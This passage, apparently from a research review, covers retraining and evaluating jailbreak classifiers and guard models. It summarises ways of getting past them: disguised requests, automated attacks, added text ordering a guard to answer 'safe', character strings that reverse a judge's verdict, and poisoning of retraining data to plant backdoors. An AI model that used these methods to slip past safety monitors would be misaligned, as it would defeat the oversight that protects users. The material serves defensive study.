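The table compares this method's recall with that of a classifier that was never retrained and one that was retrained on correct labels for every prompt.

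| Method | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining, self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks that the classifier missed from 4.2% to 0.3%, and training on the classifier's own labels worked as well as training on human labels. In the last month of data, the fixed classifier caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one caught 99.7%.

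Retraining a classifier on its own labels can work when attacks change in small steps. Suppose customers of the bakery move gradually from direct requests to hints. The classifier scores the first hints at 0.8 and labels them harmful. After retraining, it might give a score of 0.7 to a subtler hint that it would have scored at 0.4 the week before, so it can label that one correctly too. But if a harmful request arrives in Welsh and scores 0.02, the classifier labels it acceptable, and retraining makes the classifier more confident in that mistake.

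The attacks that Piet and colleagues studied suited their method. They included only jailbreaks that people had written by hand, that fit in a single message and that work with many harmful requests. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the classifier or don't adapt to it. Reusable templates are probably the easiest attacks to track because they spread unchanged from person to person. The results don't cover attackers who split a request across several messages or write a new disguise whenever the old one fails.

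The accuracy of the classifier's "harmful" self-labels also depends on how common jailbreaks are. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% the classifier would flag about 3,890 jailbreaks and 20 benign prompts. If only 0.1% of prompts were jailbreaks, it would flag 997 jailbreaks and 999 benign prompts per million. A developer with real traffic should therefore have people check the flagged prompts before retraining, which at these rates means about 2,000 checks per million prompts.

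### When self-labels fall behind

Self-labels matched human labels only when the starting classifier was very good. When it started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained classifier could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the researchers compared methods at 0.3%.

| Retraining interval, after one week of initial labels | Recall, self-labels | Recall, human labels |
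|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Waiting a month between updates removed almost all the benefit of self-labels, since a classifier that was never retrained caught 95.5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, even weekly updates with self-labels did slightly worse than no retraining (97.5% against 98.0%). With human labels, the update interval hardly mattered. It also mattered little for the classifier that started with a month of labels, which did as well in the last month of data with monthly updates as with weekly ones.

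Self-labels also worked less well than human labels for classifiers that take less compute to train. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 94.6% with self-labels and 99.7% with human labels, all at a false positive rate of 1%. When the researchers kept the larger model fixed and trained only a new final layer, self-labels lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. These are single runs, so a one-point difference may be noise, but the gaps of four to five points between self-labels and human labels are more convincing.

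A developer could also retrain when the attacks change instead of on a fixed schedule. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors incoming attacks as a group and signals when their distribution has shifted enough to justify recalibration or new examples. The detector works alongside a classifier that judges each prompt.

### Retraining on only the most uncertain prompts

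Training on every past prompt takes more compute each week, so Piet and colleagues tried keeping only the prompts the classifier was least certain about. They started with a month of human labels, retrained weekly on the classifier's own labels, and measured recall at a 1% false positive rate. Recall was 99.8% with all the data, 97.8% with either the most uncertain half or quarter, and 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth. A classifier that was never retrained had 98.0% recall, so weekly retraining on only the most uncertain prompts did not improve recall.

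The likely reason is that self-labels are least reliable on these prompts. A prompt that scores 0.55 gets the label "harmful", and if the scores are well calibrated, that label is wrong 45% of the time. Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive in a week, and self-labels are wrong for 40% of the 100 most uncertain ones and 1% of the rest. Then 4.9% of the labels are wrong in the full set, 8.8% in the most uncertain half and 40% in the most uncertain tenth.

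If people labelled those 100 prompts with 95% accuracy, only five labels would be wrong. The experiment did not test this approach, which is ordinary uncertainty sampling. Its results therefore count against training on uncertain self-labels, but they do not show whether people should label uncertain prompts first. The researchers also did not try training on a random half of the data, so part of the loss may be due to the smaller training set.

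Human labels might not fully remove the loss, because Ming and colleagues' hard examples made a poor training set on their own, even with checked labels. A developer who sends annotators the prompts the classifier is unsure about should probably also keep some that it classifies confidently in the training set.

### Detecting jailbreaks by their effects

Neither self-labels nor uncertainty helps with an attack that the classifier confidently passes. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector, which tests whether a prompt's wording can unlock harmful answers on many subjects:

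1. Keep only prompts to which the protected model gave a harmful answer, according to a moderation model.
2. Have a language model separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and send the results to a small language model.
4. Call the text a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

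The swap in step 3 is necessary because models sometimes answer an undisguised harmful request. A long story on one harmful theme may also get ten harmful answers, but they count as one kind because they will all be about that theme.

At a false positive rate of 1%, this detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained classifier did clearly better on these attempts, but the detector did better on 2,800 prompts from two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset.

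| Attack | Caught by the effects detector | Caught by the self-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 40% | 9% |
| GCG | 59% | 12% |

The classifier's low figures show that weekly retraining on familiar jailbreaks had done little to prepare it for these attacks. The effects detector doesn't use the classifier's score, so it can find a jailbreak like item C, which every model scored at 0.02, if the disguise also works with other requests. It would probably miss the bakery's shopping question, because that question makes sense only for recipes.

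It also acts after the model has answered, so it can't prevent the first harmful response. It is more useful as a source of items for annotators. Piet and colleagues also tried adding its detections to the classifier's automatically, which raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. They report that it caught 75% of the jailbreaks that got past the classifier and produced harmful answers. But at 99.8% recall the classifier misses only seven or eight jailbreaks, so the 75% is probably three out of four. The test on the two automated attacks is much better evidence.

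Developers can get new attacks from people too. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic says it expects people to discover new jailbreaks and plans to keep improving its defences. It runs a bounty programme and hires outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates a similar search. Every week or month, it looks through public datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to a knowledge base.

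### From one observed attack to a thousand variants

A developer who finds a new attack may have only a few examples of it to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked whether that is enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. In their best method, a language model summarised the strategy of an observed jailbreak and imitated it for other harmful requests, making about 1,000 attempts per strategy. They then retrained the guard model Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on ordinary prompts from WildChat, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate close to where it was.

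The researchers tested six attack strategies against three language models. After the guard model trained on variants of just one example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new requests using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of those strategies. One altered version used Morse code where the observed attack had used a different code.

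The second result is more relevant because attackers will change a disguise that stops working. But the benchmark tested only observed attacks and close variants of them, so it measures how quickly a defender can fix a known weakness, not how well the guard model resists a new family of attacks.

When the researchers filled the training set by repeating the observed example, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full number of variants. A more capable generator also helped, though less consistently. A simpler defence, which blocked prompts that matched text patterns, worked well against the observed strategies but much less well against altered versions, as one would expect of a method that relies on surface features.

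Refusals of ordinary WildChat prompts rose only slightly, partly because the guard model had just trained on WildChat prompts, as Peng and colleagues point out. They did not test harmless prompts in the same disguises as the attacks, so they can't rule out that the guard model learned to block the disguise itself. This is a serious possibility, because Qi and colleagues found false alarms when their harmless training data lacked disguises.

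The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume in their benchmark that a developer can identify these after the model has answered, but they acknowledge that acting this late may be inadequate where one harmful answer could cause great damage. The approach suits cases where an attacker needs many answers over a long period, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones.

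### Selecting prompts that look unfamiliar

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the discovery of new attacks by updating a classifier whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's internal representation of prompt $x$, $\mu_c$ the average representation of class $c$ (safe or unsafe), and $\Sigma$ a matrix that describes how representations vary within the classes. The distance from the prompt to the class is

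$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

A prompt counts as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer class exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that 99% of training prompts fall below it. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method can select a prompt that the classifier confidently labels safe.

The method recognised 95.5% of prompts in ten kinds of disguise as unfamiliar. However, the classifier had already trained on a separate set of jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so some of the disguises may not have been entirely new to it. The classifier then needed a median of two updates, each on one prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a disguise, and its F1 on plain prompts stayed at about 85%. These results look better than they are, because the test set for each disguise contained only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything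 in that disguise would have scored perfectly.

Unfamiliar wording is also an unreliable sign of new kinds of harm. When Ming and colleagues tested the method on two new categories of misinformation, its detector never triggered, because the requests were in ordinary language. F1 was 18.8 on one category and 70.1 on the other. They were comparing the method with their own system, but this failure is what one would expect from the method's design.

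### Six updates in production

Ming and colleagues' system combines reports from Sangfor's security team with an automatic search for conversations whose meaning is far from the training data. The search groups these conversations into clusters, and a person reviews only clusters with at least 30 conversations. Once a person confirms a threat, the system generates examples and retrains the classifier in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

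The table covers five threats over six rounds of updates. For each threat, it shows the original classifier's F1 and the F1 just before and just after the round that added the threat to the training data.

| Threat | Round | Original classifier | Before its round | After its round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 2 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 3 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
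| Help with gambling | 4 | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 5 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 6 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update fixed the threat it targeted, and later updates did not undo the fix. But the earlier rounds improved performance on later threats by only 3 to 11 points. A developer can therefore become very good at closing gaps while the classifier remains weak against new threats. This fits Qi and colleagues' conclusion that training has to continue.

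The system closed 14 of the 15 gaps that appeared between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the generating models wrote poorly. The bakery's Welsh variants might cause the same problem. The vendor reported these results itself, but the tests used real traffic, and the researchers have published the test sets for six of the threats.

Updates can also damage a classifier. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that further training on harmless data alone cut one guard model's refusals from 85% to zero, in a test with only 20 harmful prompts. Ming and colleagues guard against such losses by training each version from the same base model on all the data they have kept. They release a version only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier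 one. If an update goes badly, they can return to the previous version.

### Manipulation of the retraining data

If a classifier learns from recent traffic, anyone who can send a prompt has some influence over its training data. An attacker could use this to make later versions miss certain harmful requests. They could also cause false alarms, so that the classifier blocks legitimate users and the company has to weaken it or switch it off. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies an attacker who controls a small fraction of the observed jailbreaks that the *Rapid Response* method learns from and uses them to plant backdoors, which are hidden faults that certain inputs trigger.

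Self-labels offer little protection because nobody checks them. Piet and colleagues' good results assume that no one is trying to exploit the loop. Automatic generation can increase the risk, since one bad example may influence a thousand variants. Peng and colleagues had already warned that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works might design attacks around it.

Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make such manipulation harder. A developer can also limit how much training data comes from any one source, and test each new version on trusted examples that users did not supply. The jailbreak that prompted the update keeps working until these checks are finished.

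## Testing whether robustness to jailbreak variants has improved

After retraining a classifier, a developer wants to know whether it resists jailbreak variants better than before, and whether the training method caused any improvement. Measuring resistance requires attacks that were absent from training, preferably from someone trying to beat the new classifier. To answer the second question, the developer also needs a comparison in which only the training method changes. Most published tests lack either such attacks or such a comparison, and the automated judges that score many of them make large errors.

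### What a comparison must hold fixed

Suppose the bakery trains one classifier on messages that a committee of models disagreed about and another on random messages. If the first catches more recipe requests, the bakery can attribute the improvement to choosing messages by disagreement only if both classifiers had the same label budget, amount of training data, base model and false positive rate.

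The label budget and the amount of data are separate because one human label can cover many texts. An annotator who checks one shopping question may supply a thousand training examples if other texts inherit its label. Comparing methods at equal budget shows which makes better use of annotators, and comparing them at equal data shows which examples are more useful for training. Developers should measure the budget in money or hours, because adversarial examples take more of both to collect than ordinary ones.

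The base model can matter more than either. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of several language models. One test used a dataset of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in data to hijack an AI agent, and no examples from it were used in training. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks when it used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none when it used activations from Qwen-3.5-2B. A developer who changed the base model and the training data together could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the data.

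### How a classifier gains recall by flagging more

The false positive rate is the easiest of the four to overlook. The table sorts 100 invented variants of the recipe request and 1,000 harmless messages by the old classifier's score.

| Old classifier's score | Recipe variants | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 60 | 10 |
| From 0.3 to just under 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Below 0.3 | 20 | 940 |

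With a threshold of 0.5, the old classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose that retraining raises every score without changing the order, so that 0.3 becomes 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.65. The new classifier then also flags the messages in the middle row, which raises its recall to 80% and its false positive rate to 6%. A developer who tests only on attacks will see only the higher recall and report that the classifier misses half as many. But if the developer moves the threshold to 0.65, the new classifier flags exactly the same messages as the old one. A classifier that had really improved would catch more variants, say 75, while still flagging only ten harmless messages.

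Fomin found a similar effect by changing only the wording of the instructions given to a language model that judged prompts. The share of prompt injections the model caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the wording that led it to catch 93%, the model also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from one dataset.

Developers also need realistic harmless prompts to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, one detector then flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. Two classifiers with equal false positive rates on curated prompts may therefore have very different rates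 in use. The study used only 200 Dolly prompts, and with a sample that small, a 1% target allows just two false alarms, so a couple of odd prompts can shift the threshold a lot.

The area under the ROC curve summarizes performance across all thresholds, but it doesn't avoid this problem. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, and it gives weight to false positive rates that no company would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues found cases where it was high although the detector caught few attacks from one family at a strict threshold. They also found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one family could make it catch fewer of others. They recommend reporting recall for each attack family at a fixed, low false positive rate, which is good advice for guard models too.

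### Known families, held-out families and adaptive attackers

The weakest useful test uses new wordings from known attack families. The bakery might train on some shopping questions and test on others. This shows whether the classifier has learned more than the exact sentences, provided that the test items really differ. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published attack set shared the same underlying request and varied mainly in the string of characters at the end. Hundreds of such prompts test little more than one would, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

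A test on held-out families is stronger because the classifier can't rely on disguises it saw in training. Fomin's experiment, which combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, shows how misleading the usual random split can be. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the area fell to 0.912. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscored a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

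Part of the reason may be that most of these datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Another classifier that Fomin trained identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. One of them, which the abstract calls "adversarial training", discourages a classifier from relying on dataset identity and doesn't involve training on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes other work that found inflated scores under standard splits. It also describes an evaluation that combines a fixed, low false positive rate, removal of duplicates across datasets, and testing on datasets left out of training.

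However, a new dataset doesn't necessarily contain a new disguise. The classifiers in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) were trained on four sources of jailbreaks and tested on prompts from five others, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Those two consist mainly of plain harmful requests, so they test whether a classifier trained on disguises can recognise undisguised requests. A test of new disguises has to divide the data by disguise, as Qi and colleagues did when they reserved 30 for testing. The result still depends on how the researchers group the disguises. If Morse code and a letter-substitution code count as separate families, the held-out test is easier than if all codes count as one.

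The strongest test uses an adaptive attacker. Fomin warns that leaving out datasets doesn't measure robustness to adaptive attacks, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used such attacks to get past twelve recent defences. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful if it works within a set number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the old classifier and a 1% chance of getting past the new one. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds 64% of the time against the old classifier and 18% against the new one. A report should state the number of attempts, the time allowed, and whether the attacker could see only verdicts or also scores and model weights.

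The attacker also has to look for new attacks against each classifier. If a developer only replays attacks that fooled the old classifier, as in Dinan and colleagues' test, almost any change will look like an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured time to failure, because contractors attacked each classifier directly.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

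*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public sources, and the other 145 were new. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

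Young suggests that the gap may be due to contamination, meaning the guard model had trained on some of the public test prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, or the gap may come from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones are, so a guard model that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

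Recall doesn't depend on this mix, and Young's published figures are detailed enough to estimate it. The ranges in the table allow for every possible result on the ten new harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
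| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The mix explains nearly all of Llama Guard's 26-point gap but very little of Qwen3Guard's. The estimates also cast doubt on Young's advice to prefer guard models with small gaps where new attacks are likely. IBM's Granite Guardian has the smallest gap, but it flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in each group and passed only 65.7% of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

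Qwen3Guard's drop is probably due in part to the new prompts being harder. Many of them avoid openly harmful words and present the request as business or research. Across all the guard models, 87.3% of the business-framed attacks got through. But some prompts that Young counts as harmful look harmless. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model that passes these prompts may be following its own policy correctly.

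It's hard to say how much contamination contributed. If the new prompts were harder for every guard model, Llama Guard's recall should have fallen too. It stayed about the same, which suggests that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard had some advantage on the public jailbreaks, many of which date from 2022 and 2023. But Llama Guard caught so few of either group that its result is weak evidence. The advantage could also come from training on similar jailbreaks, which is legitimate. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

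A researcher could separate these explanations by rewording the public prompts and writing new prompts in the same styles. A guard model that had memorised the public prompts would do worse on both sets, while one that had learned the styles would do well on both and fail only on the unfamiliar framing.

Young's results are good evidence that a guard model can have a high benchmark score but poor recall on prompts written in another style. They don't show which training method is better, because the ten guard models differ in almost every way. The instructions given to a guard model can also affect its accuracy. Young tried seven prompt templates on five of the models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while the smaller ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

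### Attacks on prompts that guard models already flag

A guard model that misses a disguised request might have missed the plain version too. To rule this out, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, took five of the strongest guard models in a benchmark of 19 and kept only the harmful prompts that all five flagged. They left each prompt intact and added text designed to change the verdict, such as a false notice that the safety categories had changed, a puzzle, or an order to answer "safe". A language model revised the added text in response to the guard model's output.

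Kang and colleagues don't report false positive rates for the attack test. The F1 and recall on the ordinary prompts imply approximate rates if half of those prompts are harmless, as the benchmark's paired design suggests. The table gives these estimates for two subjects, alongside the attack success rates.

| Guard model | Attack success, all subjects | Attack success, messaging | False positives, messaging | Attack success, finance | False positives, finance |
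|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 18.3% | 39% | 3.6% | about 1% |
| LLM Guard | 64.5% | 47.0% | 25% | 33.2% | under 1% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 75.9% | 22% | 42.0% | under 1% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 75.4% | 24% | 58.8% | under 1% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 98.9% | 23% | 84.2% | under 1% |

On messaging, WildGuard resists attacks best but also flags the most harmless text, so some of its advantage may come from flagging more text overall. The finance results suggest this isn't the main reason, because all five guard models rarely flag harmless prompts there and WildGuard still has by far the lowest attack success rate.

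The filter makes it clear that the added text caused the failures, but it also removes the prompts that some guard models miss without any attack. WildGuard missed about 23% of the harmful finance prompts in their ordinary form, and its 3.6% attack success rate excludes all of these. The remaining prompts are probably more blatant than average. A developer needs both figures to estimate how much harmful text would get through.

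The guard models were also more robust on severe risks than on milder ones. Kang and colleagues compared the two using prompts based on the EU AI Act, which bans some practices outright, such as subliminal manipulation. Attacks succeeded less often on the eight banned categories than on less strictly regulated ones such as insurance bias, and WildGuard's failure rate on the banned categories was close to zero. The researchers suggest that severe harms are easier to recognise and that robustness training has focused less on milder ones. Alternatively, severe prompts may start with higher scores, so an attack has to lower them further to reach the threshold. Either way, a single average can hide a weakness in the milder categories or exaggerate the danger in the severe ones.

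### Errors by automated judges

Jailbreak tests can involve thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another model judge whether each answer is harmful. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four such judges on the HarmBench validation set, which has 596 responses, each labeled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for the task. The other three were general language models that Gao prompted to classify responses as harmful or not.

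Human labellers judged about 45% of the responses harmful by majority vote. The table includes the share that each judge would label harmful, calculated from its precision and recall. The last column gives the share of correct "harmful" verdicts that Gao could reverse by adding harmless text around the response, such as an educational introduction.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses it would call harmful | Verdicts reversed |
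|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 100% |

The same responses could therefore produce an attack success rate of 53% or 3%. Adding a single refusal sentence before the harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the general models' correct verdicts. If a retrained system apologises more often before giving harmful answers, its attack success rate would fall without any reduction in harm, which could mislead its developer. Two people checked 80 of the responses whose verdicts Gao had reversed and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful.

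HarmBench's classifier resisted these changes, but not an attack that used its weights. Gao reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts with a short string of optimised characters. The three general models are small, Gao didn't tune their instructions, and two of the reversal rates are based on only 16 and 47 responses. More capable judges may do much better, but researchers should check them on human labels first.

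Errors matter most when a defence works well. Let $s$ be the true share of attacks that produce a harmful response, and let $T$ and $F$ now stand for the judge's true and false positive rates. The judge will report an attack success rate of

$$r=sT+(1-s)F.$$

HarmBench's classifier has a $T$ of 97.4% and, from Gao's figures, an $F$ of about 16%. If retraining cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 20% to 17%. The false positive rate on plain refusals is probably much lower than 16%, but even a few per cent would hide most of this improvement.

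Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. In this example, that gives 14% instead of 1%, because precision falls when harmful responses become rare. Solving the equation for $s$ gives a better correction:

$$s=\frac{r-F}{T-F}.$$

This works only if the researchers measured $T$ and $F$ on responses like those in the test. When $s$ is small, a slight error in $F$ can still overwhelm the result, so people should check all the apparent successes if there are few enough.

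*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a sensible way to choose a judge. It compares six candidates on 200 labelled jailbreak prompts and responses. A judge that matched strings of text agreed with the labels 56.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for Llama Guard 2. The resulting benchmark used a larger language model, Llama-3-70B, as its judge. Its rules barred people who submitted attacks or defences from using that judge themselves, because they could have tuned their methods to its mistakes.

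### What the training studies compared

A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no study comparing disagreement-based and random selection on unseen jailbreaks at equal labeling cost, though one may exist. *MultiBreak* uses uncertainty to choose training examples for a model that writes attacks, so it doesn't test whether selection makes a classifier more robust.

*SAGE* (2025), which concerns attacks on computer networks, comes closer. It uses active learning to train a model that chooses a defence for each input, and reports that stratified random sampling needed far more labels to reach similar results. The method also remained effective at attack strengths absent from training. But a stronger or weaker version of the same numerical attack is more like a new wording of a jailbreak than a new family of jailbreaks.

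In a direct test, researchers would use one base model and label two sets of prompts from the same pool, say 2,000 chosen at random and 2,000 on which a committee of models disagrees. They would train several classifiers on each set with different random seeds and set each classifier's threshold to give the same false positive rate on real traffic. They would then test the classifiers on held-out attack families and against adaptive attackers. Repeating the test with the same number of adversarial variants added to both sets would show whether choosing prompts by disagreement still helps when a developer uses adversarial training.

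None of the main training studies combines all these features. In the table, selection counts as isolated if a comparison changed the rule for choosing examples but not the number of labels. The last column covers attacks used to test the classifier, not attacks that adapted only during training.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Selection isolated? | Attack families held out? | Adaptive attacker in the test? |
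|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | Active learning and random selection | Only as a mix of rules | No | No |
| Baumler and colleagues | Disagreement-aware, uncertainty and random selection | Yes | No | No |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Disagreement-selected and ordinary images as examples in a prompt | Partly; pool sizes differed | No | No |
| Balashankar and colleagues | Ways of labelling generated sentences, with and without active selection | Yes, but not for harm | One kind of rewrite | No |
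| Dinan and colleagues | Training on attacks and on ordinary offensive messages | No | No | Yes |
| Vidgen and colleagues | Successive rounds of human-written texts | No | No | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Equal amounts of data with and without attacks | No | One attack method, for the intermediate classifiers | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | A language model with and without classifiers | No | Yes, for the improved version | Yes, for the prototype |
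| Deng and colleagues | Rounds of generated data, and complete guard models | No | No | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Fixed and adapting attacks, with equal numbers of examples | No | Yes | Yes, in separate tests |
| Ilin and colleagues | Training with and without generated prompts | No | No | No |
| Piet and colleagues | Self-labels and human labels | No | Two automated attacks | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Repeated examples and generated variants of observed attacks | No | Only altered versions of known attacks | No |
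| Ming and colleagues | All, hard and mixed sets of generated examples | No | Yes, for threats not yet added | No |
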